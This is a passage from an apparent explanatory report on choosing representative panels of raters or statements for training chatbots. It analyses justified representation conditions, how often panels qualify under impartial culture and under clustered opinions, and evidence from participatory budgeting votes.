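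The results for language models are weaker. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on synthetic questions about favourite colours. The worst-served group got about 9% of its proportional share, compared with none under a standard method. On a larger set of instructions, with GPT-4.1 in place of human evaluators, that figure rose from 38% to 50% for preferences about style, but only from 13% to 14% for preferences about expertise. These experiments show that the method can run on a language model, but they are weaker evidence that it makes the model representative.

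Varying the answer also seems better suited to some questions than others. It is harmless for film recommendations, but two people who asked the same political question could get opposite answers without knowing that the policy was proportional.

### Choosing statements instead of people

Another approach is to choose the content proportionally, so that stakeholders' influence on the result does not depend on a majority of panel members. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) study how to pick a short list of statements that represents a population. A language model can write new statements, so the candidates need not be fixed in advance.

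One of their conditions assigns every person to one statement on the list, with each statement serving about $n/k$ people. The list fails if $n/k$ or more people would all prefer the same unlisted statement to the ones assigned to them. Suppose each camp in the running example likes only its own statements, and the list has one from A, three from B and one from C. The A statement can serve only 20 of camp A's 50 people. The other 30 would all prefer another A statement, so the list fails. Because each statement serves only about $n/k$ people, one popular statement can't satisfy the condition for a larger camp, as one popular candidate can under JR.

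This method depends on a model's predictions of what people would endorse. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, prove that the guarantee weakens gradually as the predictions get worse. If predicted levels of agreement are off by at most $\beta$, and the generated statements fall short of the requested level by at most $\delta$, the guaranteed level of agreement falls by at most $2\beta + \delta$, though groups may also need to be larger to have a claim. This result is less reassuring if the errors are large for one particular group.

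In *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*, Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues (2026) describe a system that in effect selects a new panel each time a user asks a question. If a user asks whether there should be mandatory national military service, the system picks perhaps 10 out of 1,000 simulated individuals, prompts each one for a response and combines the responses into one answer.

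The selection rule gives each person a budget of 1 and starts with a very high standard for approving a response. As the standard falls, people approve more responses, and a response joins the list once its supporters' remaining budgets total at least $n/k$. The result satisfies a version of PJR+ at every standard, so a developer doesn't have to choose an arbitrary threshold, as they do when inferring approvals from shared answers.

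Kraiczy and colleagues tested a faster version on political opinions and on personal advice from Reddit, and it met their condition more often than random selection or a common clustering method. But they measured whether the selected responses represented simulated people. If the simulation portrays a minority inaccurately, the responses could meet the condition and still misrepresent that minority. They also leave for later work how the system should combine the selected responses into one answer. That step could bring back the original problem, because a model might receive ten proportionally chosen views and still write an answer that follows the six most similar ones.

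Lists of statements work well for answers that can present several views, and perhaps for drafts of written principles. They are less helpful when the chatbot has to choose between actions, such as complying with a request or refusing it.

### What a lone member can do without winning votes

Counting only the decisions that a small group wins may underestimate its influence. A lone member can point out a harm that the others missed, persuade them to change a draft, or record a dissent that the developer acts on later. This matches Coyne's evidence role, in which an annotator contributes information and doesn't need a majority.

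A member's chance to persuade the others depends on the process. Raters who compare responses separately never hear one another's reasons, so a lone rater can't persuade anyone, but members of a panel that drafts principles together can try to. Halpern and colleagues mention the Habermas machine, an AI mediator for group deliberation, as one tool for reaching shared positions. A lone member might get a reservation into the shared text this way, though a search for common ground could also leave out whatever only one person cares about.

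OpenAI's public consultation is some indirect evidence that a seat can give a group influence, since participants' disagreements led to amendments to the Model Spec without a binding vote. But the company chose which amendments to adopt, so the consultation is weak support for relying on one person to represent a fifth of the population.

The theorems and voting experiments can't show whether a seat gives a group influence, because they treat each member's judgements as fixed before anyone combines them. A developer could investigate this by comparing a panel's drafts before and after discussion, or by retraining the reward model without one member's labels and checking whether the chatbot behaves differently.

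The developer can also give lone members some formal protection. A rule might let any member send a draft principle back for discussion once and require a written reply to the objection. For comparison data, the developer can similarly store every member's answer under their name or a code. If it keeps only the majority's labels, nobody can later tell from the data that one camp's member objected every time.

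## Why does nearly every panel qualify under impartial culture?

Knowing that a panel satisfies justified representation is informative only if many other panels would fail, and how many fail depends on the ballots. Under impartial culture, a standard random model of voting, hardly any panels fail. With enough voters, a developer could pick a panel at random and be almost certain that it qualifies.

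### Ballots by coin flip

Under *impartial culture*, each stakeholder approves each candidate with the same probability $p$, independently of every other approval. Candidates therefore differ in popularity only by chance, and a stakeholder who approves one candidate is no more or less likely to approve any other.

*Guide to Numerical Experiments on Elections in Computational Social Choice* (Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2024) dates the first use of impartial culture to 1952, when Guilbaud studied how often majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a pattern known as the Condorcet paradox. In that version, voters rank the candidates and every ranking is equally likely. The guide covers papers from three AI conference series up to 2023. Of the 35 that ran experiments on approval elections, 31% used impartial culture or a close variant.

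Impartial culture is very simple, so researchers can easily compare their results with one another's. The guide reports general agreement that it is unrealistic, but still supports using it as a common yardstick alongside other models. *Likelihood of the Existence of Average Justified Representation* (Han, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a neutral base case in which preferences have no inherent structure. With approval ballots, researchers must also choose $p$. Values of 0.1 or 0.15 are more common than 0.5, and the guide describes small values as more realistic, especially when there are many candidates.

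### The threshold

A justifying group is a set of candidates that already meets the JR condition for a panel of $k$. Elkind and colleagues worked out how many candidates such a group needs under this model.

Take any $s$ candidates and one outsider. A voter adds to the outsider's claim by approving the outsider and none of the $s$. The voter approves the outsider with probability $p$ and rejects each of the others with probability $1-p$. Since these decisions are independent, the probabilities multiply to give

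$$p(1-p)^s.$$

In a large election, this is roughly the share of voters who approve the outsider and have no representative among the $s$. JR requires that share to be below $1/k$ for every outsider. Elkind and colleagues prove that, if $m$ and $k$ stay fixed while the number of voters $n$ grows, there is a sharp divide:

- If $p(1-p)^s < 1/k$, the probability that *every* set of $s$ candidates is a justifying group tends to 1.
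- If $p(1-p)^s > 1/k$, the probability that *no* set of $s$ candidates is one tends to 1.

To prove the first part, write $p(1-p)^s = 1/k - \varepsilon$, and let $X$ be the number of voters who approve the outsider and none of the $s$. On average $X$ is $n(1/k-\varepsilon)$, so it has to exceed its average by $\varepsilon n$ to reach the quota. But the voters decide independently, so $X$ usually strays from its average by something on the order of $\sqrt{n}$, which becomes negligible beside $\varepsilon n$ as $n$ grows. Elkind and colleagues make this precise with the Chernoff bound, a standard result about sums of independent variables. A related result, Hoeffding's inequality, gives a simpler upper limit on the probability that $X$ reaches the quota:

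$$e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}.$$

This bound covers one pair of an outsider and a set. There are $\binom{m}{s}$ sets with $m-s$ outsiders each, and the probability that at least one pair fails is at most the sum of the pairs' separate failure probabilities. The number of pairs stays fixed as $n$ grows, while the bound for each shrinks exponentially, so the sum tends to zero.

The second part reverses the argument. The average of $X$ is now above the quota, and $X$ is very unlikely to fall below it. One outsider with that much unrepresented support disqualifies a set, so every set fails.

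For a panel of ten, the dividing line is $1/k = 0.1$.

| Candidates chosen ($s$) | $p(1-p)^s$ when $p = 0.24$ | Values of $p$ for which no set of $s$ is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.240 | above 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.182 | 0.113 to 0.887 |
| 2 | 0.139 | 0.133 to 0.587 |
| 3 | 0.105 | 0.184 to 0.325 |
| 4 | 0.080 | none |

At $p = 0.24$, any three candidates narrowly fail and any four are enough. Four are also enough at every other value of $p$, so this is close to the hardest case. A higher $p$ gives an unchosen candidate more supporters, but also makes each supporter more likely to approve someone already chosen. When $p$ is below 0.1, fewer than a tenth of voters approve any given candidate, so no group is entitled to a representative and even the empty set passes. When $p$ is 0.9, one candidate is enough because nearly everyone approves them.

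Elkind and colleagues checked the theorem by simulating elections with 5,000 voters, 100 candidates and ten seats. For each value of $p$ they generated 1,000 elections and tested one random set of each size from one to four. The results matched the predicted ranges almost exactly. Only sets of three differed visibly, starting to fail at slightly lower values of $p$ than predicted and recovering at slightly higher ones. Near those values $p(1-p)^3$ is so close to 0.1 that 5,000 voters are too few for a sharp transition.

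### Why half a panel is always enough

To find how many candidates are enough whatever $p$ is, take the worst $p$ for each $s$. Setting the derivative of $p(1-p)^s$ to zero gives $p = 1/(s+1)$, where the value is

$$\frac{1}{s}\left(1-\frac{1}{s+1}\right)^{s+1}.$$

The second factor grows with $s$ but stays below $1/e \approx 0.368$, which is less than one half. The worst case is therefore below $1/(2s)$, which is at most $1/k$ when $s$ is at least $k/2$. So in a large election, any set of at least $k/2$ candidates is very likely to be a justifying group, at any $p$ strictly between 0 and 1. Adding members never takes away anyone's representative, so with high probability every full panel qualifies, and would still qualify after losing up to half its members.

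Half the panel is slightly more than necessary. The worst case is below $1/(es)$, so $k/e$ candidates, or about 37% of a panel, are enough. But a third is too few. Elkind and colleagues give the example of a panel of fifteen with $p$ around 0.17. For any five candidates, about 6.70% of voters back a given outsider but none of the five, which is just above the limit of 6.67%.

The calculus shows that full panels qualify, but an argument by Xia (2025), in *A Linear Theory of Multi-Winner Voting*, better explains why. In an ideal election, the ballots match the model's probabilities exactly, with no random variation. The candidates are then interchangeable, so they all have equal support and every pair has the same number of supporters in common. At least one panel satisfies JR in any election, so in this one every panel must. A real election with enough voters differs from the ideal one too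 little to change the result.

The theorem is due at least as much to the symmetry of the model as to the weakness of justified representation (JR). At least one panel always satisfies JR, and impartial culture removes every difference between panels that could make another one fail.

### The three camps with random ballots

In the three-camp example, each stakeholder approves five of the fifteen candidates. Suppose instead that stakeholders approve each candidate independently with probability $1/3$. They still approve five on average, but the camps disappear. A panel of five qualifies if, for every candidate not on it, fewer than 20% of stakeholders approve that candidate but no one on the panel.

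| Raters chosen | Expected share backing a given outsider and none of those chosen |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% |
| 1 | 22.2% |
| 2 | 14.8% |
| 5 | 4.4% |

When the number of stakeholders is large, a panel needs only two raters to qualify, and any two will do. The developer could pick those two at random and fill the other three seats however it liked.

Pairs qualify reliably only when there are many stakeholders. With 100 stakeholders, an outsider's unrepresented support averages 14.8 against a quota of 20, but any of the thirteen outsiders might reach 20 by chance, and a given pair fails more than half of the time. With 1,000 stakeholders, the average is 148 against a quota of 200, and the chance that even one of the 105 possible pairs fails is below 1%.

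Full panels have a much wider margin. Even with 100 stakeholders, the chance that any of the 3,003 possible panels fails to qualify is less than 0.04%.

### What happens with a hundred voters

A margin that is ample for five seats and fifteen candidates can be too small for a larger panel and pool. Bredereck, Faliszewski and colleagues (2019), in *An Experimental View on Committees Providing Justified Representation*, studied elections with 100 voters, 100 candidates and ten seats, which allow about 17 trillion possible panels. They also proved that counting the qualifying panels is #P-hard, so there is probably no fast method that works for every election. They therefore estimated the proportion of panels that qualify by sampling. At each value of $p$ they tried, from 0.015 to 0.375, they generated 500 elections and tested one random panel from each.

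At every value of $p$, at least 80% of these random panels satisfied JR. In a later study of how much proportionality conditions matter, Boehmer and colleagues call the share of all panels that satisfy JR in a given election the election's *JR-fraction*, and they also propose estimating it from random panels. With 500 panels, an estimate near 80% has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points.

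The theorem might lead one to expect nearly 100%, but 100 voters are too few for that. For a full panel of ten, the worst value of $p$ is $1/11$, or about 0.09. The expected number of voters who approve a given outsider and no panel member is then

$$100 \times \tfrac{1}{11}\left(\tfrac{10}{11}\right)^{10} \approx 3.5,$$

against a quota of 10. An outsider needs nearly three times the expected number to have a claim, and the probability of that is only about 0.27%. However, there are 90 outsiders, and the panel fails if any one of them reaches the quota. On average, $90 \times 0.27\%$, or about a quarter of an outsider, does so per election. These cases tend to come together, in elections where the panel happens to leave unusually many voters without a representative. Allowing for that, the chance of at least one is about 20%. That leaves about 80% of panels qualifying, in line with the lowest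 rate that Bredereck and colleagues observed.

This problem quickly disappears as the number of voters grows. With 1,000 voters, the quota is 100 and the expected number is 35. A given outsider is so unlikely to reach the quota that the chance of even one failure among all 17 trillion panels is less than 1 in 10,000, whatever the value of $p$. A developer could skip the JR test after polling a few thousand people if their approvals were independent coin flips.

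### Do stronger conditions rule out more panels?

JR guarantees little, but in these experiments every random panel that satisfied it under impartial culture also satisfied the stronger conditions PJR and EJR.

One reason is that the groups these conditions protect are rare. To deserve two of the ten seats, a group needs 20 of the 100 voters, all approving the same two candidates. At $p = 0.09$, the expected number of voters who approve a given pair is below one. Even at $p = 0.375$, the highest value tested, it is about 14. Some pairs do reach 20 by chance at that value, but each voter then approves nearly four panel members on average, and EJR requires only one voter in the group to approve two. Han and colleagues prove a general version of this for large elections. Once $p$ is high enough for groups that deserve two or more seats to appear, voters in such a group already approve, on average,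 at least as many panel members as the group deserves, whichever panel wins.

Xia's symmetry argument also covers EJR+. At least one panel always satisfies EJR+, so under impartial culture every panel does, except with a probability that shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. Xia shows by a separate calculation that every panel is also in the core. These results are due more to impartial culture than to the conditions themselves. For example, Kehne calls EJR+ "relatively discerning" on real and synthetic ballots.

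Unlike EJR, *average justified representation*, which Han and colleagues study, cannot always be met. It requires that if a group deserves $\ell$ seats and agrees on $\ell$ candidates, its members have at least $\ell$ representatives each on average. EJR requires only that one member have at least $\ell$ representatives. In large elections under impartial culture, either at least one panel almost surely satisfies the average condition, or almost surely none does. For panels of five, almost surely none does when $p$ is between 0.2 and about 0.327.

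The running example shows how narrow the difference can be. Any 20 of an outsider's supporters form a group that deserves a seat, so we can look at the 20 with the fewest representatives.

| $p$ | With no representative | With one | With two | Average among the 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 5.0 | 10.8 | 4.2 | 0.96 |
| 0.33 (one third) | 4.4 | 11.0 | 4.6 | 1.01 |

These are expected numbers per 100 stakeholders. At $p = 0.3$ the average is just under one representative each, so no panel passes in a large election. At one third it is just above one, so all of them pass. In each case, all panels get the same result because the candidates are interchangeable. Under impartial culture, a condition of this kind therefore gives a developer almost no help in choosing a panel, however strict it is.

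### Qualifying panels that represent few people

The theorem establishes that panels pass the test, which is a different matter from how well they represent people. With many voters, the share who approve at least one panel member is close to

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

for every panel. For five seats and $p = 1/3$, that is 87%. For ten seats and $p = 0.02$, it is only 18%. A panel in the second election qualifies even though more than four in five stakeholders approve nobody on it. JR gives them no claim, because no candidate has the support of a tenth of the voters. If stakeholders approved so few people, a developer would do better to enlarge the pool or find out why than to report that the panel had passed.

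With fewer voters, luck makes some panels better than others. Bredereck and colleagues examined this in elections with 100 voters and $p = 0.1$. They compared panels on coverage and on satisfaction, which they define by the total approvals that the panel members receive. Panels that satisfied JR ranged from very good to rather poor on both measures. Those elected by Chamberlin–Courant, PAV and Phragmén's sequential rule came close to the best available combinations of the two, while randomly chosen qualifying panels fell noticeably short. Bredereck and colleagues conclude that choosing a good representative committee requires criteria besides JR, PJR or EJR.

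### Unequal popularity and shared opinions

The result depends on all candidates being equally popular. Suppose stakeholders still decide independently, but approve each of ten candidates with probability 0.5 and each of the other five with probability 0.01. A panel of the five unpopular candidates represents only about 5% of stakeholders. For each popular candidate, about 47.5% of stakeholders approve that candidate but no one on the panel. This is far above the 20% limit, so the panel fails.

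Xia proves that if approvals are independent, then even when candidates differ in popularity, the panel of the $k$ candidates with the highest approval probabilities satisfies EJR+ and is in the core with probability approaching 1 as the number of voters grows. Other panels can satisfy JR and still be a bad choice. In the five-seat version of one of Xia's examples, four candidates have an approval probability of 2% and the rest have 98%. A panel of the four unpopular candidates and one popular one satisfies JR because the popular member represents nearly everyone. But almost nine in ten voters approve the same two candidates off the panel and at most one person on it. Two-fifths of voters would be enough to claim two seats, so the panel is not in the core.

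Independence is a stronger assumption than equal popularity, and real voters rarely satisfy it. In *Learning Real-Life Approval Elections*, Faliszewski, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026) fitted probability models to 271 real votes on local spending projects. A single model with independent approvals was seldom adequate, even when each project had its own approval rate. Mixtures of several such models, each describing a different type of voter, performed well.

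This result depends heavily on the assumption that approvals are independent, as the three-camp example shows. If each candidate kept the same approval rate (50% in camp A, 20% in camp C) but approvals were independent, a given C candidate would have on average $100 \times 0.2 \times 0.5^5$, or about 0.6, supporters who approve no one on a panel of five from camp A. These five are also the most popular candidates, so by Xia's theorem the panel would almost certainly be in the core if there were enough stakeholders. But in the example, everyone who approves a C candidate rejects everyone from camp A, so the panel fails even JR.

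## How many panels qualify when opinions come in groups, and does the impartial culture result carry over?

When stakeholders belong to camps, the share of panels that satisfy justified representation (the JR-fraction) can be anywhere from all to almost none. It depends on how many camps there are, whether each one reaches the quota, and how many candidates each has in the pool.

### Counting panels in the three-camp example

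All three camps reach the quota of 20, so a panel qualifies exactly when it includes someone from each. Each camp is missing from 252 of the 3,003 possible panels. Adding these gives 756, but that counts the three single-camp panels twice, since each of them omits two camps. So 753 panels fail, and the other 2,250, about 75%, satisfy JR.

EJR also requires a second member from camp A. A panel can then have two members from A, two from B and one from C (500 panels), two from A, one from B and two from C (500), or three from A and one from each of the others (250). The total is 1,250 panels, or 42%. The same panels satisfy EJR+, because everyone in a camp has the same ballot.

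If coin flips decided approvals instead of camps, practically all 3,003 panels would pass. Camps barely raise the number of seats needed to satisfy JR, from about two in a large election to three, but they restrict who can fill those seats. Any two candidates are enough with coin flips, whereas three candidates are enough with camps only if each comes from a different camp, which is true of 125 of the 455 possible sets of three.

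How many panels qualify depends heavily on the number of camps. In the table below, 100 stakeholders and fifteen candidates are each divided as evenly as possible among the camps, and each stakeholder approves every candidate in their own camp.

| Camps | Stakeholders per camp | Panels of five that satisfy JR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 3,003 (100%) |
| 2 | 50 | 2,926 (97%) |
| 3 | 33 or 34 | 2,250 (75%) |
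| 4 | 25 | 1,056 (35%) |
| 5 | 20 | 243 (8%) |
| 6 | 16 or 17 | 3,003 (100%) |

JR is most restrictive when there are as many camps as seats. With five seats and six equal camps, no camp reaches the quota, so every panel satisfies JR, even one that draws all its members from two camps and leaves two-thirds of the stakeholders unrepresented.

### The fewest panels that can qualify

Elkind and colleagues showed that if every candidate has at least one supporter, at least $m-k+1$ panels satisfy JR, and that some elections have exactly that many.

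Suppose 100 stakeholders choose five raters from 20 candidates. The first 20 stakeholders approve only candidate 1, the next 20 only candidate 2, and so on up to candidate 4. The last 20 approve candidates 5 to 20. A qualifying panel must include candidates 1 to 4, and any of the other 16 can take the last seat. Only 16 of the 15,504 possible panels qualify, so a developer who drew panels at random would need 969 attempts on average to find one.

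The proof that there can't be fewer uses the greedy procedure, stopped after $k-1$ picks. If the people chosen so far already satisfy JR, any of the $m-k+1$ remaining candidates can take the last seat, which gives the required number of panels. If they don't, some candidate still has at least $n/k$ uncovered supporters. Each earlier pick also covered at least $n/k$ new voters, and there are only $n$ voters, so these $k$ candidates together represent everyone, each covering a block of exactly $n/k$. Each of the $m-k$ candidates outside this panel has a supporter in some block and can replace the panel member who covers that block. The new panel also qualifies, because the swap leaves fewer than $n/k$ voters unrepresented. Including the original panel, there are again at least $m-k+1$.

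The condition that every candidate has a supporter is necessary. If the last 20 stakeholders approved only candidate 5, a single panel would qualify.

### Groups that overlap

Opinions can also be highly structured without ruling out any panel, as an example from Han and colleagues shows. Suppose 25 stakeholders come from five countries and five professions, with one person for each combination. Ten candidates, one for each country and one for each profession, compete for five seats. Everyone approves the candidates for their own country and their own profession, so each candidate has five supporters, exactly the quota.

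All 252 panels satisfy JR, and even EJR. If a panel leaves out a country's candidate, it must include at least one profession's candidate, who represents someone from that country, so the four other people from that country fall short of the quota. But a panel of two country candidates and three profession candidates leaves six people unrepresented, while a panel of all five country candidates, or all five profession candidates, represents everyone. Only these last two panels satisfy average justified representation.

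### Voters on a line or in a square

Qualifying panels are easy to count when opinions form clear-cut camps, but real opinions probably shade into one another. *An Experimental View on Committees Providing Justified Representation* also tested two spatial models, in which voters and candidates are random points on a line or in a square and each voter approves every candidate within a certain distance. Bredereck and colleagues again tested random panels of ten in elections with 100 voters and 100 candidates. The lowest share of panels that qualified was 14.2% on the line and 19.8% in the square, compared with about 80% under impartial culture.

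The rates were lowest when voters approved roughly a tenth of the candidates, and a rough calculation for the line shows why. If the line has length 1 and voters approve candidates within 0.05 of them, each voter approves about ten candidates and each candidate has about ten supporters, which is the quota. A random panel of ten leaves a little over a third of voters without a representative, about the same share as with coin flips at $p = 0.1$. With coin flips, however, those voters have little in common, and a candidate outside the panel has on average only 3.5 of them as supporters.

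On the line, the unrepresented voters are neighbours. If two adjacent panel members are 0.2 apart, the ten or so voters in the middle of the gap approve no one on the panel, but they all approve a candidate at its centre. Ten randomly placed members leave a gap that wide, or an equivalent one at an end of the line, about 90% of the time. So a random panel should qualify only about 10% of the time, which is not far from the 14.2% observed.

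Few of these failures involve the stronger conditions. When voters approved an average of about ten candidates or fewer, every panel that satisfied JR also satisfied PJR and EJR. With longer ballots, some panels satisfied only JR, more often on the line than in the square. Bredereck and colleagues reported similar results for several other models and some real elections, and considered it an open problem to find a convincing model in which the three conditions differ significantly.

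EJR+ rules out more panels than JR does. Casey and Elkind tested random panels of ten in elections with 500 voters and 50 candidates, using three other models. In one, resampling, each ballot starts as a copy of the same central ballot, and some of its entries are then redrawn at random. JR was easy to satisfy in many settings, and lowering the quota from 50 to 46, the Droop quota, made little difference. The panels satisfied EJR+ far less often, and its Droop version less often still.

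This is to be expected if voters share a single taste. When voters are noisy copies of one another, a panel with even one or two of the favoured candidates represents nearly everyone, so JR rules out few panels. But if almost everyone approves the same 40 candidates, those voters are also entitled to nearly all the seats, and a random panel that gives two or three seats to the other ten candidates can fail EJR+. Resampling is therefore more informative about disagreement within a camp than about competition between camps.

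### What happens with real ballots

The best evidence from real elections comes from participatory budgeting, where people vote on local spending projects. In their study of how much proportionality matters, Boehmer and colleagues used 369 of these votes, each with 69 to 95,899 voters and 7 to 138 projects. They ignored the projects' costs and treated each vote as an election to choose half of the projects, so $k$ was $m/2$, rounded down.

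The JR-fraction could be estimated for 360 of the 369 votes, and it varied widely. In many votes nearly every panel satisfied JR, as earlier simulations had suggested. But in 24, at most a quarter of panels satisfied JR, and in 56, at most 5% satisfied EJR+. In 275 of all the votes, at least one panel satisfied JR but not EJR+, and in 70 the same panels satisfied both. The rest were not solved within the time limit.

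When few panels qualify, a candidate can be indispensable without being especially popular. In a 2017 vote in Warsaw, one project with middling support was in every JR panel that the researchers sampled, while the most and least popular projects appeared about equally often. Across the votes in which EJR+ excluded more than 5% of panels, the average correlation between a project's number of approvals and how often it appeared in JR panels was only 0.22. Approval counts would therefore be a poor guide to which candidates a qualifying panel must include.

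### How the panel's size changes the result

The fraction can also change abruptly when the panel gains a seat. This happens in the three-camp example, even though every row uses the same ballots.

| Seats | Quota | Panels that satisfy JR | Panels that satisfy EJR+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50 | 57% | 57% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 74% | 74% |
| 4 | 25 | 70% | 29% |
| 5 | 20 | 75% | 42% |
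| 6 | 16.7 | 87% | 22% |
| 8 | 12.5 | 98% | 12% |
| 10 | 10 | 99.9% | 3% |

A larger panel lowers the quota, so more groups have a claim, but it is also more likely to include someone from each camp by chance. At four seats, camp B reaches the quota for the first time, and camp A becomes entitled to two seats under EJR+. From five seats onwards, no new camp gains a claim under JR, so only the second effect remains and the JR-fraction climbs towards 100%. Under EJR+, the camps keep gaining claims to more seats. With ten seats, they are entitled to exactly five, three and two, and only 100 of the 3,003 panels give them those numbers.

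In real ballots groups overlap, so the pattern is harder to predict. Boehmer and colleagues describe a 2022 vote in Warsaw's Praga-Północ district in which JR was easy to satisfy with between 20 and 60 seats but restrictive outside that range. In the same district's 2017 vote, the fraction of selections that satisfied JR changed sharply at 19 seats, when one more project reached the quota. The fraction can also change when no new project reaches the quota. In a 2018 vote elsewhere in Warsaw, every project had reached the quota by 23 seats, but the fraction kept rising and falling after that.

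One reason is that a lower quota also strengthens the claims of groups that already met the higher one. If a candidate has 30 supporters, a panel can leave 20 of them unrepresented when the quota is 25, but not when it is 20. A developer choosing between panels of five and seven should compute the fraction for both sizes, because a result for one size or election may not hold for another.

### Can votes on projects stand in for votes on raters?

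None of these experiments used ballots cast for raters. Boehmer and colleagues chose budgeting votes because there is little real data on approval elections for several seats. The only other large real-world collections they knew of came from two blockchains and were too big for their experiments. *How to Sample Approval Elections?* (2022) also compared its artificial elections with real budgeting votes.

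Unlike raters in this kind of election, projects have prices. This may matter less than it seems, since Boehmer and colleagues note that a project's cost is less strongly and consistently linked to its number of approvals than one might expect. A bigger concern is the number of seats, which they set at half the number of projects because this produced the most elections in which EJR+ ruled out more than 5% of panels. The general pattern held when they tried smaller shares, down to a tenth, but a developer might choose five raters from several hundred candidates, which is a much smaller share than any they tried.

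The reasons for approving a project also differ from the reasons for approving a person. Someone may approve a playground because it is nearby, so voters on the same street will tend to approve the same projects. Stakeholders choosing raters for political controversies would presumably look for shared opinions instead, if the ballot includes the candidates' views. If it gives only names and occupations, their approvals may reflect familiarity or an impression of competence, and could show almost no trace of the political camps.

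The budgeting votes are therefore good evidence that real approvals can be structured enough for JR to exclude most panels, but the figure of 24 out of 360 is poor evidence of how often this would happen with raters.

### Panels with no members in common

Even when few panels qualify, those that do can be very different from each other. In 329 of the 369 budgeting votes, there were two JR panels with no member in common, and in the other 40 there were two that shared at most three. Each panel contained half of the projects, so when the number of projects was even, two panels with no overlap split the whole pool into halves that both satisfied JR. For EJR+, there were panels with no overlap in 189 of the 269 votes that could be solved.

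In the running example, the fifteen candidates divide into three JR panels with no members in common. The first has two members from A, two from B and one from C; the second has two from A, one from B and two from C; and the third has one from A, two from B and two from C. Only the third fails EJR+. The other two satisfy both conditions, but their members might still answer many questions differently, because people in the same camp don't agree on everything. So a panel's passing isn't evidence that the chatbot would have behaved the same way with any other qualifying panel.

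Some qualifying panels are isolated, meaning that replacing any single member leaves a panel that does not qualify. *Reconfiguring Proportional Committees* (Dong, Frank and colleagues, 2025) constructs an extreme case for every panel size of three or more. The three-seat case has 27 voters, so the quota is nine. Nine of the voters are divided into three trios, and each trio approves its own candidate. The other eighteen voters approve none of these three candidates. Each possible group of one voter from the nine and eight from the eighteen also has a further candidate, approved by all its members and no one else.

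The panel of three trio candidates satisfies JR. Each excluded candidate has nine supporters, but one belongs to a trio and already has a representative, so only eight are unrepresented. If an outsider replaces one of the three, at least two people in that trio lose their representative, and at least ten of the eighteen people outside the trios still have none. Some excluded candidate then has nine unrepresented supporters, so the panel fails JR. Every other qualifying panel therefore keeps at most one of the three.

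In general, a panel of $k$ can be so isolated that every other qualifying panel differs from it in at least $k-1$ members. If one member of such a panel resigned, the developer would have to replace nearly everyone else too. But this example needs almost 400,000 candidates for three seats, so it shows what the definition allows more than it shows a practical risk. In the three-camp example, anyone from the same camp can fill a vacant seat.

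Dong and colleagues also prove that a developer can always get from one JR panel to another by replacing one member at a time, if the panels in between only have to protect groups of at least two quotas. If the first and last panels are each elected by PAV, the Method of Equal Shares or Phragmén's sequential rule on the same ballots, the developer can choose replacements so that every panel in between fully satisfies JR.

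### Does the impartial culture result make the condition useless?

Someone who had read only about impartial culture might argue as follows:

1. Under impartial culture, nearly every panel satisfies JR.
2. Stakeholders' approvals resemble impartial culture.
3. A test that nearly every panel passes can't help anyone choose a panel.
4. So JR is useless for choosing raters.

Boehmer and colleagues raise a similar worry about earlier experiments. If conditions like JR rarely excluded anything, imposing them would hardly limit a developer's choice of panels, and satisfying them would be a weak reason to recommend a voting rule.

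The first premise is true when there are enough voters for the size of the panel and the pool. The second is false for most of the real ballots that Faliszewski and colleagues modelled. Independence seems especially unlikely on the questions an elected panel would have authority over. A stakeholder who approves one candidate because of their views on immigration is more likely to approve others who share those views and to reject candidates who oppose them.

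Without assuming impartial culture, one could argue more cautiously that most panels satisfy JR in most real elections. The budgeting votes give this some support. In 336 of the 360, more than a quarter of panels satisfied JR, and in many of them nearly all did. The claim is especially likely to hold for large panels drawn from small pools. With ten seats in the three-camp example, only three of 3,003 panels fail JR, so the test rules out almost no panels even though the camps are perfectly distinct. A developer who wants a more informative test in that case could use EJR+, which only 3% of the panels pass.

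### Is the condition right to exclude nothing?

A defender of JR could accept the first premise but deny that it counts against JR. Under impartial culture, approvals are independent and all candidates are equally popular, so there are no camps to protect. On this view, a high JR-fraction is the correct result, because the panels differ only by chance and a test that separated them would be picking up noise.

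That seems correct for impartial culture itself, but a developer who finds that every panel passes cannot conclude that the stakeholders have no camps. Six camps of 16 or 17 people are as distinct as five camps of 20, but every panel passes with six camps and only 8% pass with five. In the example with countries and professions, everyone belongs to two obvious groups and every panel still passes. Members of a camp may also have scattered their approvals over so many candidates that no candidate reaches the quota. In these cases every panel satisfies JR, even though some represent people much better than others.

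The developer can instead look for structure directly, for example by shuffling the ballots. Each candidate keeps the same number of approvals, but these are reassigned to stakeholders at random, separately for each candidate. This breaks any link between approving one candidate and approving another. In the three-camp example, shuffling would raise the JR-fraction from 75% to about 99%, so the camps account for nearly all of the failures. With six equal camps, the fraction would be close to 100% both before and after shuffling, so the developer would need another measure, such as how often stakeholders approve both candidates in a given pair.

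### Panels are not random draws

The third premise is right about choosing between two panels that both satisfy JR, since the condition gives no reason to prefer either and the developer needs other criteria. But JR can also be used to reject bad proposals, and its value for that purpose depends on how often the panels that people actually propose would fail. The JR-fraction instead measures how often a panel would pass if every set of $k$ candidates were equally likely.

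Approval voting can fail to choose a qualifying panel even when most possible panels qualify. In the three-camp example, 75% of all panels pass, but approval voting always elects five people from camp A, and a panel made up only of that camp fails.

A similar gap appears in data on real opinions. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (Revel, Milli and colleagues, 2025) used answers to ten questions about campus protests from Remesh, an online platform where participants write comments and vote on one another's. Each question had 105 to 310 participants. The task was to choose eight comments to highlight, which is equivalent to choosing a panel of eight.

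| How the eight comments were chosen | Questions on which they satisfied JR |
|---|---|
| Most approvals overall | 3 of 10 |
| Highest approval in the least favourable of three political groups | 5 of 10 |
| Highest scores from a classifier that reads the text for qualities such as respect and reasoning | 10 of 10 |

JR was not hard to satisfy here, because the greedy procedure never needed more than two of the eight places. Choosing the most popular comments still failed on seven questions, presumably because many of those comments appealed to the same people. Choosing comments with approval across the left, centre and right helped only somewhat, since other groups mattered too. The classifier did best, although it used no votes. Revel and colleagues suggest that the qualities it scores highly may appeal to a broader range of groups, but also that this could be an artefact, because participants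 voted on few comments and a model predicted the rest of their approvals.

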